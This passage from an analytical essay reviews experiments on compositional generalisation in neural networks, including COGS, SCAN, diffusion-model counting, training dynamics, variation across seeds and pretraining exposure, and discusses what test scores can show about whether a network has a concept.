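The standard deviations also indicate that most of these networks learned something less than a general rule about noun phrases. If each network had either learned that noun phrases are interchangeable or not learned it at all, an average of 55 percent would come from a mixture of perfect scores and zeros, with a standard deviation of about 50 points. The actual standard deviation was 18, so most of the networks must have handled some of the new sentences and not others. This fits the view that a learner can have a concept to a degree, but it fits poorly with Fodor's picture of a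 reusable part that works the same way wherever it is used.

The final jump to 92.4 percent may come partly from how closely the artificial constructions resemble the tested one. They look like "the dog a2 a deck", where "a2" is a nonsense word. They have the same word order as "the dog on a deck", and their logical form differs from that of a prepositional phrase only in its label. Moisio and colleagues correctly point out that the network still has to generalise to a different structure, but they also say that similarity seemed more important than diversity in an earlier study of rare phrases such as "a beautiful five days". Adding the same number of constructions that look nothing like a prepositional phrase would help to separate the effects of similarity and diversity.

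With natural constructions alone, the networks reached about 70 percent accuracy. The gains were smaller on SLOG, a related dataset with more kinds of structural tests, where changes to the data raised average accuracy from 27.7 to 47.7 percent. Most of this gain came from more varied noun phrases, but the benefit was uneven. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 80 percent on one kind of nested clause but reached only 1.8 percent on subjects with a relative clause.

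### 120 versions of SCAN

COGS isn't ideal for comparing words with structures, because it is hard to give it as many noun-phrase constructions as nouns. SCAN is simple enough to allow a more even comparison. Moisio and colleagues varied the number of verbs and constructions in SCAN by adding up to 90 nonsense verbs, up to 90 verb-phrase constructions and up to 16 constructions that reorder three verb phrases. In one new verb-phrase construction, "walk avaa left" means "turn left, walk, turn left, turn left".

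For each of the three types, one item appeared in training only in its simplest setting. The verb "jump" appeared only by itself, the verb-phrase construction "opposite" appeared only in "walk opposite right", and the reordering construction also had a single simple example. The test then used these items in longer commands.

There were 120 training sets, one for each combination of five levels of verb diversity, six of verb-phrase diversity and four of reordering diversity. Fourteen small Transformers were trained on each set, for a total of 1,680. The sets were all about the same length, except for one shorter set with nothing added, so the amount of text could hardly explain the differences in results.

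Accuracy changed in much the same way for all three types. It was between 0 and 3 percent when the training data had few constructions of the tested type, and between 60 and 90 percent when it had many. Moisio and colleagues found no significant difference between words and structures when their diversity was similar.

This is good evidence that structure itself isn't the obstacle. However, each new SCAN structure has its own marker word, such as "avaa" or "opposite", so the network can treat the structure partly as a word with an unusual meaning. The network gets less help in COGS, because the words "on the table" look the same after a subject as after an object. It has to recognise that the phrase they form with the noun can be either a subject or an object.

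More varied training examples didn't always improve accuracy. With 90 added verbs and no added verb-phrase constructions, the networks handled "jump" correctly 93 percent of the time. Adding 90 verb-phrase constructions lowered this to 76 percent. With only 10 added verbs, the same change raised accuracy on "jump" from 3 to 14 percent.

Moisio and colleagues attribute the fall to the fixed size of the training sets. SCAN starts with three verb-phrase constructions that appear freely, so if the same number of examples were spread evenly over 93, each construction would have about a thirtieth as many. More variety in the phrases gives a network some extra evidence about how commands fit together when it has few verbs to learn from, but once it has plenty, added variety mostly leaves fewer examples of each construction.

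These results also show that a tester can't judge how hard such a test is only by how different it is from the training data. A common measure of difficulty, proposed by Keysers and colleagues in 2020, compares how often combinations of parts occur in the training and test data. They found that accuracy fell as these frequencies diverged, but in the SCAN experiments it rose. Adding constructions that never occur in the test makes the training data less like the test, but it also helps the network generalise.

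### Why did the Transformers score zero?

Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, had proposed another cause for the zeros in COGS, the format of the answers. In training, prepositional phrases occur only in objects, and COGS numbers things by word position, so the formula for such a phrase never contains a low number such as x1. The formula also never comes first among the statements about who did what. "The cake on the table burned" requires both a low number and first position. None of the networks' answers put a prepositional phrase first.

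Wu and colleagues therefore changed the training sentences without changing their meaning. They moved some objects to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lent", and inserted the filler word "um" to shift the numbering of the words. This raised the Transformer's accuracy on subjects with prepositional phrases from 0 to 20.5 percent. They also added participial phrases, such as "a leaf painting the spaceship". Accuracy was 24.7 percent when these had their own label in the logical form, and 82.7 percent when they shared the label used for prepositional phrases.

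Moisio and colleagues accept that the format matters but dispute what the participial phrases show. If low numbers and word order were the problem, participial phrases should help just as much when they appear only in subjects, since the test's unfamiliar phrases are in subjects. They repeated the experiment to test this prediction.

| Where participial phrases appeared in training | With their own label | With the label of prepositional phrases |
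|---|---|---|
| Subjects and objects | 32.0% | 83.8% |
| Subjects only | 0.2% | 81.8% |

When participial phrases had their own label, they helped only if they appeared in both places. This suggests that the network must be trained on participial phrases in the same position as prepositional phrases before it treats the two as the same kind of phrase. With the shared label, "painting" is in effect a new preposition. Training already included prepositional phrases in subjects, so only the words are new and the test becomes one of lexical generalization.

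I would expect both explanations to be partly right.

Format can't fully explain the low accuracy, because accuracy was still only about a fifth with filler words and reordering, and Transformers averaged only 4.5 percent on these sentences in Wu and colleagues' own revised dataset, which uses random numbers instead of word positions. But format does matter. In the SLOG experiments, networks often mishandled questions such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?" by marking more than one thing as unknown. Changing only the order of statements in the logical form reduced the share of answers with this mistake from 63 percent to 18 percent.

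Format and length explain more of the failures on deeply nested sentences. Deeper sentences are also longer, so their formulas contain position numbers that never appeared in training. When Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end, making them longer but no deeper, the networks did far better on new depths.

A third view is that the object-to-subject test requires something the training data can't support. According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts argued in 2025 that the task is not "well-posed". They showed that a lexical test becomes harder when the new word's surroundings differ from those of similar words, and that the structural test becomes easier when some of its sentences are added to the training data. They also found that pretrained models, whose earlier training had included such subjects, handled them without trouble. Moisio and colleagues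 reply that this shows only that these particular structural tests are harder than these lexical ones. Yao and Koller's pretrained models scored zero on the same kind of sentence, so pretraining on a structure is evidently not always enough, though the answer format may have contributed to their failure.

Wu and colleagues make the strongest case that the test is unfair, though they think it is worth running. Many languages treat subjects and objects differently, and learners presumably discover this partly from what they never hear. Suppose subjects could contain prepositional phrases, but did so in just one sentence in a thousand. The chance of seeing no such subjects in 24,000 randomly chosen sentences would be 0.999^24,000, or about 4 in 100 billion. A learner that assumed the training data was a random sample would be right to conclude that such subjects were forbidden.

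People don't seem to reason so strictly. Kim and Linzen think that children probably don't hear modifying phrases in every possible position, yet learn a general rule for them. The Transformers that scored 92.4 percent largely generalized in the same way. The experiment didn't include a language in which subjects really can't contain prepositional phrases, so it doesn't show whether those networks would learn such a restriction.

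Systems other than ordinary Transformers can also have this problem. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) describes one that scored 100 percent on all 18 lexical groups of COGS and failed only on the object-to-subject sentences, where it scored 0. The paper attributes the failure to training data that lacked a grammatical operation on the left side of the verb.

### Negation in a simulated room

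Variety has a similar effect when the learner acts instead of translating sentences. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained a network to follow instructions in a simulated room. One experiment tested the concept "not". The room contained two objects, and the instruction was to find either a particular object, such as a box, or something that was not a box. The network was trained on positive instructions for every object but negative instructions for only some, and the test used negative instructions for the rest.

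| Objects used with "not" in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

After training on six objects, the network did worse than guessing when tested on new ones. Given two objects, it went to the one it should have avoided more than 50 percent of the time. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five objects in the negative training set. That meaning fits all its training on "not" but doesn't help with a new object. With 100 objects, the network would have to learn a much longer list, which makes this solution less likely. It did much better on new objects after this training, though slightly worse on familiar ones.

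The same paper shows that variety can come from how a learner sees objects as well as from how many it sees. Hill and colleagues taught networks to put three objects on a bed, and tested them with seven others that the networks had only learned to lift. In a flat grid seen from above, accuracy was 40 percent. When the view moved with the network and showed only the nearby squares, accuracy rose to 60 percent, close to the 63 percent in a three-dimensional room. The instructions and the logic of the task were the same in all three cases. Each condition had only five networks, but the difference between the two grid views was statistically significant.

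### More pictures, worse counting

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* that an image generator's accuracy doesn't have to rise steadily with the amount of training data. They trained diffusion models, which produce pictures by gradually removing noise, on simple computer-generated scenes. In three separate tasks, the models had to give a sphere and a cube the right colours, place one sphere at a given angle from another, and draw the right number of spheres, from one to ten. A separate classifier, almost perfectly accurate on real scenes of this kind, judged the results.

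The models' accuracy on colours and angles was above 90 percent at every size of training set from 2,000 to 100,000 pictures. Counting was nearly perfect with 2,000 pictures, much worse with 10,000 and 50,000, and good again with 100,000. The models did well at counting with 2,000 pictures because they had memorised the pictures and were reproducing them. They could not memorise 10,000 pictures, and needed more than that to learn to count. When trained on 10,000, they drew a single sphere correctly every time but ten spheres only 44 percent of the time, although the training set had as many pictures of ten spheres as of one.

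Some of the difficulty comes from crowded scenes rather than from number itself. When Jeong and colleagues used up to ten objects in the colour and angle tasks, accuracy with 10,000 pictures also fell, though less than for counting. Restricting the spheres to a fixed grid made counting much easier, but three spheres always filled the first three places in that grid, four filled the first four, and so on. A model could therefore succeed by learning which places to fill, without learning anything about number that would carry over to another layout.

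The order of difficulty changed again when the test required new combinations. Jeong and colleagues held back some pairings, such as a particular colour with a particular number, but made sure the models saw each colour and number in other pairings. Accuracy on the missing pairings fell as they held back more of them. It fell most for angles, less for counting and least for colours, whereas counting had been the hardest of the three concepts to learn from a moderate number of pictures.

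### What one score can settle

One set of Transformers scoring 92.4 percent is enough to refute the claim that Transformers can't handle a familiar phrase in a new role, provided that the test required them to generalise. A score of zero wouldn't prove the claim, because Transformers trained on a different set of examples might have scored higher.

A score of zero is still informative about the particular network tested. If a network learns to interpret prepositional phrases in objects but fails on all 1,000 sentences with the same phrases in subjects, it has not learned to treat noun phrases as interchangeable. Training a new network on more varied sentences changes the conclusion about the architecture, but not about the original network. People are usually asking about the architecture when they ask whether "neural networks" can have a concept.

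Testing at several training-set sizes helps only if the tester varies the right thing. Someone who enlarged COGS by 60 percent with more sentences of the kinds it already contained would see accuracy stay at about 2 percent, and might reasonably conclude that the Transformer had reached its limit. Someone who compared counting models trained on 2,000 and 10,000 pictures would conclude that more data made them worse. The same issue affects the probes in the original unit tests, since more varied examples improved the probes without changing the pretrained encoders.

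## Does the result depend on how far learning has gone?

Two networks trained on the same examples can get different test scores because their training stopped at different points or they started from different random weights. A tester who runs a test once, on one trained copy, assumes that learning has finished and that the copy is typical. Either assumption can be wrong even when accuracy on familiar data looks normal.

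### Small blue triangles come last

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models to draw circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training set contained large red circles and objects that differed from them in only one property. A small blue triangle therefore differed in at least two properties from everything in the training set.

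By about the fourth epoch, or pass through the training data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes but still made nearly everything red. It began to use blue correctly in the easier new combinations around the 20th epoch, and for small triangles around the 40th. A tester who stopped training at the 20th epoch would have concluded that the model couldn't combine the three concepts.

Okawa and colleagues explain the delay with a simple model. Suppose a task needs *n* separate abilities, and the network has a probability *p* of acquiring each one at every step. The probability that it has all of them after *t* steps is

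(1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.1, a network has a 65 percent chance of having a given ability after 10 steps, but only a 28 percent chance of having all three. The chance of having a given ability reaches 90 percent after 22 steps, and the chance of having all three does so after 32. The combination comes later even though combining abilities adds no difficulty in this model. The model is probably too generous to real networks, since it assumes that abilities are independent and never lost.

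The scoring also makes the change look more sudden. Okawa and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the shape, the size and the colour were right. If shape and size are always right and colour is right 10 percent of the time, the product is 10 percent, while the average is 70 percent. The average rose much more smoothly during training, but they consider it deceptive. They have a point if the test is for the whole combination, because a red triangle doesn't count as a blue one. But a tester who sees only the product could easily miss that the network already gets two of the three properties right.

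More training doesn't help if the network has too few examples. The model learned to change colour once the training set had about ten large blue circles, but it needed more examples to learn to change shape. Further training also doesn't always fix problems caused by the original training set. In one training set, the only small objects were triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. When Okawa and colleagues fine-tuned it on small circles, it lost concepts it had learned before.

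### An ability that ordinary prompts miss

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found that a network can have an ability for some time before a normal test detects it. They trained a diffusion model on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue ones. Some of the five training runs produced these almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did.

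Park and colleagues also tried adding the component for "blue" to the model's internal states and, separately, exaggerating the colour in the prompt by asking for a stronger blue than any in the training data. Both methods produced small blue circles in all five runs, from about 6,000 steps onwards. The difference from ordinary prompting was larger with photographs of faces. After 2 million steps, the model still didn't draw women with hats when prompted to, but changing its internal states could make it do so.

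They describe this using cognitive science's distinction between competence and performance. A bilingual person who speaks only one language at home is also competent in the other, but someone who observed them only at home would never hear it.

The same interventions failed before about 6,000 steps, so their later success must have depended on something the network had learned by then. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the ability was partly the tester's because the tester supplied the blueness. Park and colleagues suggest that the remaining training mostly connects the prompt to concepts the model can already vary separately. As further evidence, they put the part of the finished model that processes prompts into earlier versions of the model. In runs where the finished model responded to ordinary prompts, this worked from roughly the same step as the other methods.

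Warstadt and colleagues found a similar delay in RoBERTa, which could use a linguistic feature well before it showed a preference for doing so.

### Six passes instead of one

Longer training can also make a network rely less on a shortcut. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on pairs made of the same words, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". Judging by word overlap gives the right answer for half of the test pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. They report the median of six runs for each model.

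| Model and epochs | Ordinary accuracy | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | Average of the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 50% |
| BERT-base, 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 53% |
| BERT-large, 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 59% |
| BERT-large, 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 75% |
| RoBERTa-base, 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 55% |
| RoBERTa-base, 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 87% |

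Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by subtracting the "shortcut wrong" score from the "shortcut right" score. For BERT-base, the difference fell from 93.7 points to 18.5, but the last column, which is not in their paper, suggests that this drop overstates the improvement. BERT-base went from nearly always answering "yes, it follows" to doing not much better than guessing. It abandoned the shortcut without learning much about who did what to whom. RoBERTa-base, by contrast, kept its high "shortcut right" score and learned to answer most of the "shortcut wrong" examples correctly.

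The training examples were the same throughout, so the change came from repeating them rather than from a larger or more varied dataset. According to Bandel and colleagues, fewer than 0.1 percent of the examples went against the shortcut. Ordinary accuracy rose by only about one point in each case, so a tester who stopped training when it levelled off would have stopped much too early. On a test of whether a passage answers a question, however, going from one to six epochs made almost no difference.

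### What learning curves can show

Testing a network many times during training shows how its results change, but averaging across tasks can hide some of those changes. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) followed one model on 176 families of tasks across 20 checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training). The model improved on 164 families, got worse on one, and stayed at zero on 11. The average curve hid abrupt jumps from failure to high accuracy on some families.

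Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, fitted a logistic curve to the accuracy of Transformers on invented reasoning tasks, such as sorting people by height. If *x* is the logarithm of the number of training steps, a curve of this kind has the form

accuracy = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *x*₀))),

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* the speed of learning and *x*₀ the midpoint. With a whole curve, a tester can distinguish a network that learns late from one that will never do well. With only the beginning, this is nearly impossible. Far below the midpoint, the formula is approximately *L* e^(*k*(*x* − *x*₀)), so a network with twice the ceiling and a suitably later midpoint has almost the same early curve. A low score early in training is compatible with eventual success and with permanent mediocrity.

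Pengmei and colleagues also trained models to write out their reasoning steps before answering. Early in training, these models often gave the right answer after skipping or contradicting the steps. The steps and answers became consistent later. Someone who checked only the answers would have concluded too soon that the models had learned the intended procedure.

Researchers can also plot how well a probe detects a concept at each checkpoint and treat the curve as a record of when the network learned the concept. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) warn that nobody has independently validated this interpretation. They compared such curves with a second measurement at 19 checkpoints of two language models, for 12 concepts including parts of speech and types of named entity.

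The second measurement uses the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to determine how a small change in each internal activation would affect the error. Wang and colleagues calculated what share of the squared gradient lies along the directions that the probe uses to read the concept. If the concept takes up 10 of 1,000 dimensions, 10 random directions would capture 1 percent on average. If the concept's directions capture 4 percent, four times as much, the score is log₂ 4 = 2. The researchers then subtracted the score of a control probe that had learned random labels for words.

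This training signal usually first peaked before the probe's fastest improvement, doing so for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. For several concepts, it then fell while the probe's score stayed high, and for others it rose again much later. So a flat probe curve doesn't mean that training has stopped acting on the concept. But the signal isn't entirely independent evidence, because it relies on a probe to find the concept's directions. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) proposes a signal meant to work without labels, which researchers could watch during training to detect when a network's internal states first separate into groups matching the classes.

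### A hundred copies of BERT

Even after training a network for long enough, a tester may happen to test an unusual copy of it. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same sentence pairs, starting from the same pretrained weights. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

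On new pairs of the familiar kind, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 percent of the questions on average. On pairs that swapped subject and object, like the doctors and the lawyer, their scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. If the pass mark were 50 percent, some copies would pass and others would fail, and you couldn't tell which from their accuracy on the familiar kind of pair.

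Some of the spread might come from timing. McCoy and colleagues trained for three epochs, and Bandel and colleagues found that BERT-base's behaviour changed a great deal between the first and sixth epochs. Copies that change at different speeds would look very different partway through training. But there is also evidence that the copies divide in a more lasting way. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the same 100 copies by how easily one could move from one copy's weights to another's without passing through much worse networks. This produced essentially the same groups as separating the copies that used syntax from those that relied on word overlap.

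The contrast with familiar data isn't always so clear. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on recognising paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Most of the smaller model's variation came from the particular questions in the test. With unlimited test questions, its standard deviation would have been about 0.21 points. The larger model's would still have been 2.08, so its fine-tuned copies did differ in quality.

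Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found an even sharper split. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using 80 different random starts. In English, "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn that doesn't sing move?", because speakers move the main auxiliary verb, not the first one. The question examples in the training data fitted both rules, but some of the other sentences favoured the main-auxiliary rule. When most of those other sentences favoured it, most six-layer models scored 100 percent on the test and some scored 0. Three-layer models clustered around 70 percent, apparently because they were too small to follow either rule consistently.

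The six-layer copies split into two groups, so hardly any of them resemble the average. Zhao and colleagues checked whether this split came from scoring answers as simply right or wrong, and found the same two groups when they measured the model's error on a continuous scale. They conclude that each copy either has such a concept or doesn't, while the probability of acquiring it changes gradually with the size of the network.

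The differences may shrink in larger networks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten copies of a language model at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a list of numbers that had begun to repeat. Some copies at the smaller sizes never learned to do this, while all ten copies at each of the two largest sizes did, though at different points in training.

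Baherwani and colleagues got a model to solve the task one checkpoint early by giving it the next checkpoint's attention patterns, which determine how much each word or number draws on earlier ones. The experiment resembles that of Park and colleagues, who brought out an ability with a stronger prompt or a component for "blue", but here the researchers supplied what the network had yet to learn. The result therefore identifies what was missing and doesn't show that the ability was already there.

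A tester can conclude little about a kind of network from a single failure. If one copy in ten learns a concept, there is a 59 percent chance that five copies will all fail, and a tester needs 29 copies to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. For somebody who intends to use a particular copy, that copy's own score matters much more than how the others did.

### Comparing networks with children

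Lovering and Pavlick wanted to compare networks' learning curves with the kind of predictions developmental psychologists make. Elizabeth Spelke, for example, argues that infants begin with a few core systems for reasoning about things such as objects, agents, quantity and geometry. Susan Carey argues that children build many later concepts in stages from such beginnings, and sometimes have to replace an earlier concept with an incompatible one.

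Counting is Carey's best-known case. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four" but understand only "one". Over the following months, they learn what "two" means, then "three". Later, usually by about age four, they grasp how counting works and can apply it to all the numbers they can count to.

A tester can therefore check whether a network learns the small numbers in order and then improves on the larger ones together. Its errors should also resemble a child's. A child who understands only "one" will hand over a single toy when asked for one, and a handful when asked for three. A network that gave random quantities in both cases might have the same average score, but it wouldn't be at the same stage.

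Timing is harder to compare, because nobody knows how many training steps correspond to a month of childhood. Even the order of learning may depend more on the data than on the learner. When Park and colleagues increased the difference between red and blue in their images, the models learned colour sooner, and increasing the difference in size made them learn size sooner. A model that hadn't yet learned to combine the two properties would draw something close to one of its training classes, and the relative strength of colour and size affected which one. Whether a network matches children's order of learning could therefore depend on whether the balance of these differences in its data is similar to what children see.

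Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, interpret such comparisons by considering each learner's advantages, which they define as anything, innate or in the environment, that makes a learner more likely to acquire the ability. Suppose researchers remove all sentences with three levels of embedding from a model's training data to test whether children need to hear such sentences to understand them. If the model succeeds and has no advantage over a child, children probably don't need them either. If it fails, this suggests that children do need them, but only if the model had at least as many advantages as a child in every other respect. Otherwise it might have failed because it lacked something else, such as experience of what the words refer to.

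Children and language models each have advantages the other lacks. Children see, touch and move things, talk with other people, and hear the rhythm and melody of speech. Language models get far more text, much of it edited and punctuated, and have more precise memories. A ten-year-old has encountered roughly 100 million words, while GPT-3 had been trained on about 200 billion by 2020. Warstadt and Bowman point out that it is much easier to reduce a model's text than to give it a child's experiences, so successes by deliberately limited models are the most informative results researchers can realistically get.

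Their argument is about what people need in order to learn, but it also helps in interpreting concept tests. If a large language model doesn't pass through Carey's stages, that is weak evidence against the architecture, because the model lacked most of a child's experience. Success at the end of training is also only weak evidence that the model learned as a child does. Bowers, in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, makes a related objection to research in which networks learned words from video recorded by a camera on a child's head, or syntax from as much language as a child hears in a few years. He argues that the training environments and learning resources of networks and people are still poorly matched.

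How a network learned a concept may not matter at all. Fodor's conditions don't require people who share a concept to have learned it in the same way. Learning "seven" before "two" would be unusual, but it wouldn't prove that a network lacks either concept now.

### Having a concept to a degree

Pass marks fit awkwardly with concepts that arrive gradually. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, propose to treat having a concept as a matter of degree. Their target is Fodor's argument that nobody can learn a new basic concept. To learn that "dax" means "oval" by testing hypotheses, a learner must first be able to frame the hypothesis "oval", and so, according to Fodor, must already have the concept. Rule and Piantadosi reply that being able to express something in principle is different from having it readily available. They define the degree to which a learner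 has a concept *c* as

*T*(*c*) − *R*(*c*),

where *T* is the total information needed to specify the concept and *R* is the information that the learner still has to get from its environment.

Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with word processors. The text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits of information, and with an ordinary keyboard the typist must supply nearly all of it. With a program that has one unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters, the typist supplies only their order, which takes log₂ 19! or about 57 bits. With a button for each of roughly 4,850 sentences, the order takes about 52,400 bits, so the program already contains about 91 percent of the book's information. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94 percent, but they seem to have used natural logarithms there.) All three programs can produce the same texts, but they differ in how much information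 the typist must supply.

*R* can also be larger than *T*, which Rule and Piantadosi call anti-possession. They suggest that people's everyday ideas of time and space may make relativity harder to learn than its content alone would make it.

The same thing could happen with a shortcut. Suppose "dax" could mean any of the 18 combinations of layout, shape and edge style. Picking one takes log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits, which can serve as *T*. If a learner initially gives a 99 percent probability to the word referring to a colour and spreads the remaining 1 percent evenly over the 18 combinations, it needs log₂ 1,800, or about 10.8 bits, to reach the right one. Its score is −6.6. A learner that already gives the right combination a probability of one half needs 1 bit and scores 3.2.

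On this view, a network doesn't acquire a concept by reaching a cut-off such as the 75 percent in the unit tests, and 75 percent accuracy doesn't mean that it has three quarters of the concept. Park's model scored badly on ordinary prompts at 6,000 steps but produced the right picture when the blue was made slightly stronger, so *R* was probably small. A copy of Zhao's network that scores 0 might need a handful of examples to switch rules, or thousands. Possession of a concept could therefore be a matter of degree even though the copies split into those that score 0 and those that score 100. A tester could find out more by measuring how much further training each failing copy needs.

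The proposal is easier to apply to "dax" than to "cow", because nobody knows how many bits "cow" contains. *R* also changes with context. It falls to zero while the learner is representing the concept, so, oddly, a person has the concept "carburettor" more fully while thinking about carburettors. Engineers still have to decide whether a network is good enough to use. They can set a pass mark, but they should base it on how serious the errors would be. A cow detector that opens a gate needs a higher pass mark than one that sorts holiday photographs.

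## What if the tester does not control what the model was trained on?

In most of the experiments described so far, the testers wrote the training data or could at least inspect it. Nobody can properly do either for a large language model, whose pretraining text runs to trillions of words. Testers usually make two assumptions that can be wrong for such a model. The first is that the test material is new to the model, so a correct answer shows generalization rather than memory. The second is that a model that misunderstands a concept will misunderstand it as a person might, so a short exam like those people take will reveal the problem.

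### Slugs and wugs

In 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko told children that an invented creature was a "wug" and asked what two of the creatures were called. Children who said "wugs" must have applied a rule, because they had never heard the word before. *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) points out that the experiment would have shown very little if Berko had used "slug", because the children might have remembered hearing "slugs".

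COGS has this problem when the model is pretrained. Using "hedgehog" as an object is a real test for a network trained only on the COGS training set, where the word is always a subject. But T5 was pretrained on about a trillion words and word fragments from the web, where "hedgehog" is almost certainly an object in many sentences.

One could reply that T5's pretraining text contained no COGS formulas, so the model still had to work out how to write one with a hedgehog as the object. Kim and colleagues answer that this tests whether a model can adapt to a new task, whereas the original question was whether a learner that knows what "X saw Y" means can understand "Y saw X" without having encountered it. They are right that the questions differ, though adapting to a new task may matter more to someone who just wants to use the model.

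They replaced the held-back words in two ways. In the first, they used made-up strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in T5's pretraining text. T5 processes such a string as a series of fragments already in its vocabulary. In the second, they added new entries to that vocabulary. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each entry, and pretraining had not shaped the embeddings of the new entries.

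T5's accuracy across all 21 groups of COGS sentences fell from 83 percent to 64–69 percent with the made-up strings and to 6–32 percent with the new entries. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated how well pretrained models generalize.

### Harder words or harder sentences?

The scores might also have fallen because T5 has trouble with strange words anywhere, even in familiar kinds of sentence. To check this, Kim and colleagues wrote 12,000 sentences that used the held-back words only in the roles they had in the training data. For example, if "bahufowu" was a subject in the training data, it was also a subject in these sentences.

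| Form of the held-back words | Accuracy in new roles | Accuracy in familiar roles |
|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 96% | 97% |
| Made-up strings | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New entries with random embeddings | 37% | 79% |
| New entries with the average of existing embeddings | 7% | 38% |

With made-up strings, T5 did no better in familiar roles than in new ones. The strangeness of the words is therefore enough to explain the whole drop in performance, and nothing here suggests that T5 needed to have seen hedgehogs as objects in training. If anything, this result is evidence that T5 did generalize to new roles.

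The result was different with the new entries. When their embeddings were random, T5's accuracy was 42 points lower in new roles than in familiar ones. The words were equally strange in both, so strangeness can't explain the gap, and T5 did fail to generalize here. It's less clear what this failure implies about the original score, because a smaller version of T5 with no pretraining scored 87 percent in new roles with the same kind of entry, while the fully pretrained version of that size scored 33 percent.

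A likely reason is that a network trained from scratch starts with random embeddings for all its words, so a new entry doesn't stand out. In a pretrained network, the new entry is one random embedding among thousands that pretraining has already organised. The replacement removes earlier exposure, but it also gives the model a kind of input it wasn't trained on. The fall from 96 to 37 percent therefore isn't a reliable measure of how much exposure had inflated the first score.

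Kim and colleagues also report that more pretraining made the problem worse, but their evidence for a steady trend is weak. Accuracy in new roles was 60 percent after pretraining on 50 million tokens (words or parts of words), 92 percent after 100 million and 84 percent after a billion. The correlation between overall accuracy and the amount of pretraining was only −0.29, with a *p*-value of 0.07. The fully pretrained model was also trained on different text from the others.

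The broader argument holds up better. Every version of T5 had perfectly learned the training sentences containing the held-back words. If T5 worked by applying rules to symbols, it should then have done equally well whatever form the words took, but its performance varied with their form.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, repeated the test with made-up strings on COGS and extended it to parts of SCAN and of GeoQuery, a set of questions about geography paired with database queries. The pretrained models, T5 and BART, did much worse on the rewritten tests, but the networks trained from scratch did not, so these tests are not harder in themselves.

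We can't tell from this contrast whether the pretrained models had lost the benefit of earlier exposure or just had trouble with odd strings. A network trained from scratch has seen no English, so "bahufowu" is no more unusual to it than "hedgehog", and its score should stay the same under either explanation. The sentences with familiar roles are better evidence because they let us compare how one model handles the same words in two positions.

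Changing the words can also change which model looks best. Sun and colleagues ranked six kinds of model on each test and compared the rankings, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Rankings from repeated runs of the same test had an average correlation of 0.76. The correlation was about 0.6 between the original and reworded versions of COGS, and less than 0.3 between those of SCAN.

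Pretraining must help in ways other than exposing a model to the test words. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, did better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly hurt performance. Exposure also doesn't guarantee success. On the SCAN commands with "jump", Sun and colleagues' T5 scored 95 percent and their BART scored 0.4 percent, although the word must have appeared many times in BART's pretraining data.

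### Familiar pictures and familiar puzzles

Models that connect pictures with text raise the same difficulty. A common test checks whether they can tell which property belongs to which object, for example by distinguishing a red cube beside a blue ball from a blue cube beside a red ball. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues built artificial data so that they knew which of these pairings a CLIP model had seen. Accuracy fell steadily as the pairings became less familiar. For three public tests, they had to estimate familiarity from the overlap with COCO, a collection of captioned photographs that stood in for the training data.

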